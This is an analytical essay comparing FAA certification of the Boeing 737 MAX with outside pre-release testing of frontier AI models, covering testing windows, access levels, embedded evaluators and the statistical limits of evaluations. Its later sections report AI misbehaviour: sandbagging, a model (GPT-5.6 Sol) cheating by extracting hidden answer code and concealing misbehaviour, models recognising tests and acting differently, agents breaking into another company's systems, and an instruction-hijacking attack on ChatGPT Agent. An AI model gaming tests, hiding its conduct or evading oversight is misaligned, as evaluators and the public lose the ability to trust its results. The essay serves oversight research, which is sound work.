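A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had never evaluated its MCAS software as a complete system in its certification documents. The information was spread across several documents, some out of date, and the FAA knew too little about what the software did to judge whether Boeing had assessed it properly.

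The House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its final report in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported perceiving undue pressure.

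More thorough paperwork on the software would probably not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS largely did what Boeing had specified and the specification itself was dangerous. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's software standard, DO-178C, as a model for AI because it makes developers document their work and trace it through the software's life. This is useful, but DO-178C has much the same weakness as good laboratory practice, because engineers can show that they built the software as described even when the description is wrong.

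### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that could move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate reviewing critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits their managers from interfering with that work.

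These rules address the main failures in the MAX case fairly directly, but they may not be enough to make employees feel safe. In February 2024, an expert group required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce managers' influence, but that the new structure still left opportunities for retaliation. A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design, and it led the FAA to put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

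The FAA has continued to delegate to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that clear individual MAX aircraft for delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

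### When delegation is reasonable

The best defence of delegation is that the people who understand a new aircraft mostly work for the company that designed it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA would struggle to find that many experienced engineers, and would have to hire many of them from manufacturers.

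Supporters can also point to aviation's safety record. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash, flying aircraft that the FAA had certified with heavy use of delegation. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the system was sound, though it recommended improvements. Training, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent crashes, so it is unclear from the safety record how much delegation contributed. But the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself.

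Delegation depends on the regulator keeping enough experts to recognise a bad assumption and decide what not to delegate. If its only experts on a system work for the manufacturer, it can't tell whether they are doing the job well. It also has to learn about changes made after the first assessment, and the company's employees have to be able to report bad news without damaging their careers. All of these conditions were poorly met when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

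Another advantage in aviation is that mistakes are hard to hide. A crash is public, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and find the cause. This helps only if the regulator acts on what it learns. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened three months after the estimate.

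## What outside testers of frontier AI models receive before release, and for how long

An outside tester of an AI model usually gets a week or two with it, and depends on the developer for access and for most of what it knows about how the developer built the model. Unlike the FAA, which could keep the 737 MAX out of service until it was satisfied with the design, the tester cannot block the model's release.

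### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests how well frontier models can work on their own. OpenAI gave it generous terms, by the standards of the field, for its evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the main dates.

| Step | What happened with GPT-5 | Who controls it |
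|---|---|---|
| Agreement | OpenAI let METR test the model, subject to confidentiality | The developer chooses its testers, and a tester can refuse |
| Choice of version | METR received a first version on 10 July | The developer |
| Access | METR could give the model tasks and read its reasoning | The developer |
| Testing | METR worked for three weeks | The tester |
| Developer's comments | METR shared preliminary results on 1 August | The developer comments, and the tester decides what to change |
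| Publication | OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and METR published a report | Depends on the agreement |

Testers receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in its development. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a tester who starts four weeks early may study a different version from the one the public gets. A tester who waits for the final version may have only a few days. If the developer supplies both, the sensible compromise is to do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

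METR chose its own tests, but it could not see everything OpenAI knew. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI therefore attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. METR could not verify this. The attestation still has some value, because a company that signs one and then hides a bad result has lied rather than just withheld information.

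OpenAI received METR's preliminary results on a Friday and released the model the following Thursday. The three working days in between were enough time to correct an error in a report but not to retrain a model. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch to deal with it properly, but it was under no obligation to do so.

METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers can't tell what a report would have contained without such approval, and a tester who hopes to get access to the next model has a reason not to argue too hard with the developer. The approval may still have done no harm, since companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

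### How long testers get

The access periods below come from miclchen's list, which quotes mostly from testers' reports and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The author used an AI model for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the original documents.

| Release | Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
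| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
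| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

The list gives no window for any model released after GPT-5.5. It also omits the many models with undisclosed outside testing windows, which may have been longer or shorter. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

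The table does not show that testing windows are shrinking, because the three longest all involve METR and OpenAI, while the shortest involves a different tester and a different developer. The number of days is also a poor measure of effort, because a government institute can put many more people on a model for three days than a small nonprofit can. Some of the time also goes to things other than testing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards.

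Extra staff can't fully make up for a lack of time, because some work has to happen in order. A team might need two working days to connect its tools to a new model, four to run its tests, three to investigate strange results and five to repeat the doubtful ones. UK AISI had Opus 4.5 for eight days, six of them working days. A team on this schedule would have finished its tests on the sixth working day, with no time to check whether a strange result was real.

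Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about real evaluations. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems using tools they already have, but can't design new tests or build software suited to the model. That may be enough for a minor update to a model the tester already knows, but it isn't enough when the old tests no longer work.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo was right not to present a hurried opinion as a finding, but its refusal didn't delay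 the release. By contrast, an FDA reviewer with an unanswered question can miss the goal date and keep the drug off the market.

More time can also reverse a conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the design, and it later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that it first thought attackers could not use. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

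### The European standard of 20 business days

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most methods of evaluation and most systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. AEF-1, a private standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. No tester in the table clearly had that long. METR came closest. It received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release, but its evaluation took only 15 of those days, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release.

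The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks, though Charnock and colleagues write at one point that it requires that long. A shorter period may be enough for other risks, and a developer could argue that an updated model needed less time. The Code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked early enough for qualified evaluators and found none.

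The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not say how many days outside testers must have. Companies that sign the Code, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that have not signed, including Meta, must show this another way. A six-day window therefore does not in itself break the law, though it would weaken a signatory's claim to have evaluated its model properly.

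Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect after every testing window in the table had closed, and the Commission has had little time since then to establish what the standard means in practice. Until it objects to a short window, developers have more to lose from launching late than from rushing an evaluation.

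The Code is vaguer about access than about time. It calls for "appropriate" access, which may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only question the model and see its answers. At the middle level, they also get limited access to its internal workings, and at the highest, they get full access. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's. If it is right, a developer could in some cases satisfy the Code by letting testers do little more than a customer can.

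### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the tester can find out | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Whether an ordinary user can easily get dangerous help | Small |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A dishonest tester or a thief could misuse it |
| The model's reasoning | Whether a wrong answer reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Competitors could learn from it |
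| Internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its safety claims | Trade secrets and weak points in the safeguards could leak |
| Internal workings and weights | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions fail to reveal | Someone could copy or reconstruct the model |

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and it refuses 95 of them. The tester has learned that the safeguards block most of these questions, but not whether the model could answer them correctly. If a version without safeguards answers 70 of the 100 correctly, only the safeguards prevent an ordinary user from getting that information from the model. If it answers three correctly, the safeguards matter much less.

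Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. A tester who can read these steps may be able to tell whether the model failed because it misunderstood the task or because it decided not to try. Developers often show customers only a summary of the steps. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. That is a weak reason to hide it from a few testers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

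Some dangerous answers are too rare to find by asking. If a model gives one in 10,000 replies to a certain question, a tester who asks the question 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Access to probabilities solves part of this problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product:

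P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a dangerous answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a 63% chance, the chance of the whole answer is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A tester with these token probabilities can calculate this without seeing the model give the answer. The model's chance of producing the dangerous content is at least this high, because it could express the same content in other words. The risk to the developer is that enough of these probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design.

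With deeper access, testers can train the model further on their own examples to bring out abilities that its earlier training suppressed. This is especially important for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since anyone who downloads it can do the same. Testers can also examine and alter the calculations inside the model. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods exposed dangerous behaviour that did not show up when testers only questioned the model.

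With internal documents, outside reviewers can find flaws in a developer's argument that testing the model would not expose. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of the part of another Anthropic report that covered AI research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

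Developers have good reason to guard the weights, since anyone who steals a copy has the whole product. But testers can do most of this work without taking a copy away. They can send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's servers, or work in the developer's offices using temporary accounts that record what they do. Charnock and colleagues think such precautions can probably deal with most of the security risk, but they admit that setting up the precautions takes staff time and that companies may have few people with the right experience.

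The case for withholding versions without safeguards is much weaker, because developers already share them with governments.

### The government testers

CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI has evaluated models that remained unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

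The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other parts of the government. This gives CAISI an advantage over private testers, because judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear or biological weapon would work may require information that the government keeps secret.

The public now learns little from this work. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it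 more money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government had also not published its framework for voluntary testing by 10 September.

Developers can fix flaws that CAISI reports to them privately, and publishing some findings would help attackers. But if CAISI finds a danger and the developer disagrees, outsiders may never hear of it. CAISI could reduce this problem without revealing anything sensitive by publishing which models it tested, for how long and with what access.

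UK AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million annual budget, but like CAISI, it works through voluntary agreements and cannot demand a model. Its testing windows in the table range from three working days to eight days, about the same as CAISI's. A larger staff helps UK AISI make better use of that time, but only the developer can extend it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who arrives a week before release also misses the months when the developer trained the model and its staff began to use it. METR tried to cover some of that period in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

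That danger became more concrete in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

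In September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose a valuable partner by publishing a harsh report.

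METR's arrangement is more convincing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

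Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

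In an earlier project, separate from the embedded team, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its researchers and reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour secrecy here, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

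On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Apollo will study whether selected models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

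Apollo has four months inside OpenAI, far longer than any window before a release. But OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. That rule would probably discourage employees from raising concerns. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages either, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

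OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not know much about the company.

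Both companies still choose their evaluators and can stop working with them. Even so, the arrangement is better than Boeing's with the FAA, because METR's staff do not depend on Anthropic's managers for their salaries or promotions. But METR can only publish its objections, and has no equivalent of the FAA's power to refuse to certify an aircraft.

More companies should soon have some kind of outside evaluator. In December the White House met companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

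## Whether AI evaluation results answer the safety question

Even a tester with months of access can choose tests that reveal little about how a model will behave after release. Checking whether the evidence answers the safety question exposes gaps in a chemical or drug company's evidence, and the same check works for AI models.

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent that reads and answers people's email. An outside tester gives the agent 300 tasks with made-up inboxes. In each task the agent could send private information to the wrong person, but it never does.

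The agent that customers use will soon differ from the one that was tested. The tester probably had a checkpoint from a week or two before release, and the developer may later connect the agent to a web browser or relax a safeguard that annoyed customers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new tools and further training among the changes that could justify testing again. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds.

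The format of a safety test affects its result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, so a multiple-choice test may poorly predict how safely a model behaves when it writes its own answers or acts as an agent.

The people who use an AI system will also differ from those it was tested for. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers mostly test with a typical adult user in mind. They cite a voice assistant that in 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Most adults would have ignored the suggestion, so a tester could easily underrate the danger.

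Real use is also longer and messier than a test. Someone may use the email agent for a year, with thousands of old messages in the inbox, while each test task lasts a few minutes. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can take months to develop, so a test of a week or two would not detect it.

Finally, most tests measure a stand-in for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

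### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

If a model completes a difficult task without cheating, it can do that task. Failing doesn't prove that it can't, because a better-equipped tester might have got it to succeed.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 40 of 100 hacking puzzles. With plain instructions, the new model solves 20. With software that lets it run programs and read the results, it solves 35. A tester who has only three days stops there and reports that the model is below the limit. Another month of work on the instructions and tools would have raised the score to 55.

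To put this generally, let *s(m)* be the model's score when someone uses method *m*. If *T* is the set of methods the tester tries and *A* is the larger set available to everyone who will use the model, then

max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over A.

The tester reports the left side, but the danger depends on the right side. *A* also grows after release, as users find and share new tricks.

The AI Security Institute adjusted models' instructions and settings, trained them further, broke their safeguards and built software around them, but said it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach what a determined attacker could achieve. It thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system was safe.

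The institute also said that its quickest tests, which were automated, took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. It had low confidence that these tests showed the most a model could do. Work by experts on a particular model took another week or two, and the most thorough studies took several weeks. Most of the access windows in the previous section would be long enough for only the first two kinds of work.

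A model might also fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes METR's warning that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR had better evidence for GPT-5 a few months later because it could use an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

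Some scores overstate ability instead. A model may find a shortcut through a multiple-choice test, or a tester may tune the instructions on the same questions used for the final score. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine.

Developers who want to show that a model is safe need an upper bound on its capabilities, which is much harder to get. A low score on a hard test used to provide a rough upper bound, but this doesn't work when models pass nearly every test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes this problem in the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the model's limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers.

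### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. This made an enormous difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test contained more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of the model and one without guardrails, along with access to the model's full reasoning.

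Sol often cheated, and METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
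| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon even when its behavior is the same. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If the tester drops the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds in three of six, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours.

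METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

For a regulator who wants to know how much honest engineering the model can do, 11.3 hours is the most cautious reading of METR's results, but it may be too low, because a model that steals the answer might also have been able to work it out. If the regulator is worried about agents breaking into computer systems, the cheating is itself evidence of danger, and counting it as failure would hide that. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different figures from the same tasks.

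METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This judgment was reasonable but weaker than one based on a good measurement, because METR had to take the other scores from the developer and the trend is least useful for spotting a model that has jumped well above it.

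### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A model's score on biology questions can be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory with its help. Frontier models beat experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but a beginner who gets good advice from a model may still contaminate the cells or misunderstand the instructions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,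 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Few people would have expected this from written tests alone. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

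The trial shows that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It doesn't rule out that the models helped, because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could have been anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

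Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI help succeeded more often at growing cells (69% to 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

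The trial only approximated a real attack. The researchers simplified some of the tasks and supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined group with more practice might have benefited more from AI.

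The models in the trial are also old. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator could use the trial as a baseline, but not as evidence that a later model is safe.

A new trial of the same kind would take eight weeks, plus time for recruitment and analysis. No outside tester in the previous section had access to a model for nearly that long before release. Testers will therefore have to keep using quicker tests for most models and run an occasional trial to find out what the scores mean in practice. For example, if a trial found a large benefit from a model that scored 80% on a written test, developers could add safeguards to any later model that came close to that score.

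### Models that recognise tests

People testing an AI model have to allow for the possibility that it will behave differently because they are studying it, which is rarely a concern with the drug in a drug trial.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where 50% means guessing. The score is roughly how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors.

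The models were asked directly, so this shows whether they can recognise a test when prompted, not how often they think about being tested unprompted. A model that recognises a test also does not necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions and warns that safety claims can mislead if they confuse the two. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did.

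When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the result can be biased in either direction, as Li and colleagues point out. The model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

An invented example shows how much the first possibility could matter. Suppose that 50 out of 100 models would misbehave in real use, and that a test catches 90% of these if they don't recognise it. If none of them recognise it, the test catches 45 and the other 55 models pass. Only five of those 55 are dangerous, so passing reduces a model's chance of being dangerous from 50% to about 9%.

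Now suppose that 40 of the 50 dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches nine of the other ten, and 91 models pass, of which 41, or about 45%, are dangerous. The regulator now learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the test works just as well on models that don't recognise it. A failure would still be a good reason to investigate.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. That was probably the right decision, but evaluators would not see the same warning sign in a model that recognised tests without mentioning them.

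GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. In its report on the model, METR took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, because it thought OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

Under this reasoning, however, any behaviour could seem to confirm the evaluator's fears. To avoid that, an evaluator needs evidence about why the behaviour improved. METR says a normal evaluation before release cannot supply that evidence, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

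### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Even if the email agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, the 300 clean runs don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. By the rule of three, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by 300, or 1%. At that rate, the agent would leak private information about 10,000 times in a million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester wrote only ten different inboxes and ran each one 30 times. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the inbox, the tester has effectively made ten observations, and the upper limit is about 26%.

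The most important assumption is that the runs resemble real use. Let *u* be the share of real uses of a kind that the test left out, and *n* the number of clean runs. Since the test provides no information about the missing uses, the agent might fail in all of them. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about

(1 − u)(3/n) + u.

If 2% of real uses involve very long email threads and the test had none, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. Running the same test 30,000 times would reduce that limit only to about 2%. The tester would learn far more from a few hundred runs with long threads.

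An average failure rate is also the wrong measure when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose the agent gives in to one in 1,000 attempts to trick it into revealing private data. It would have about a 74% chance of getting through 300 test attempts without a leak. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and could use software to make them all in an afternoon. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances are probably higher.

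### Using the results and watching after release

Evaluations are still useful, because a dangerous result can be convincing even after a short test, and a developer can act on it without knowing the exact level of risk. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The Hong trial later suggested that the models of that time gave beginners only modest help, but the companies could not have known this when they had to decide.

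Tests are also useful for comparing agents. If last year's agent leaked data in 30 of 300 tasks and this year's leaks it in 3 of the same 300, the developer has probably made progress, even if neither figure predicts the rate in real use. The comparison is less reliable if the new agent is better at recognising tests or the developer trained it on similar tasks.

A regulator should give a clean evaluation result less weight if the tester was short of time or tools, or had a different version of the model. It should also ask for results with and without safeguards. Uuk recommends that the European Commission have access to the model both with and without them.

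Some failures will show up only in real use. If the email agent leaks data once in 10,000 uses, 300 test runs will very probably miss it, but a million real uses would produce about 100 leaks. If complaints and automatic checks caught even a tenth of them, the developer would have about ten cases to study and could fix the cause.

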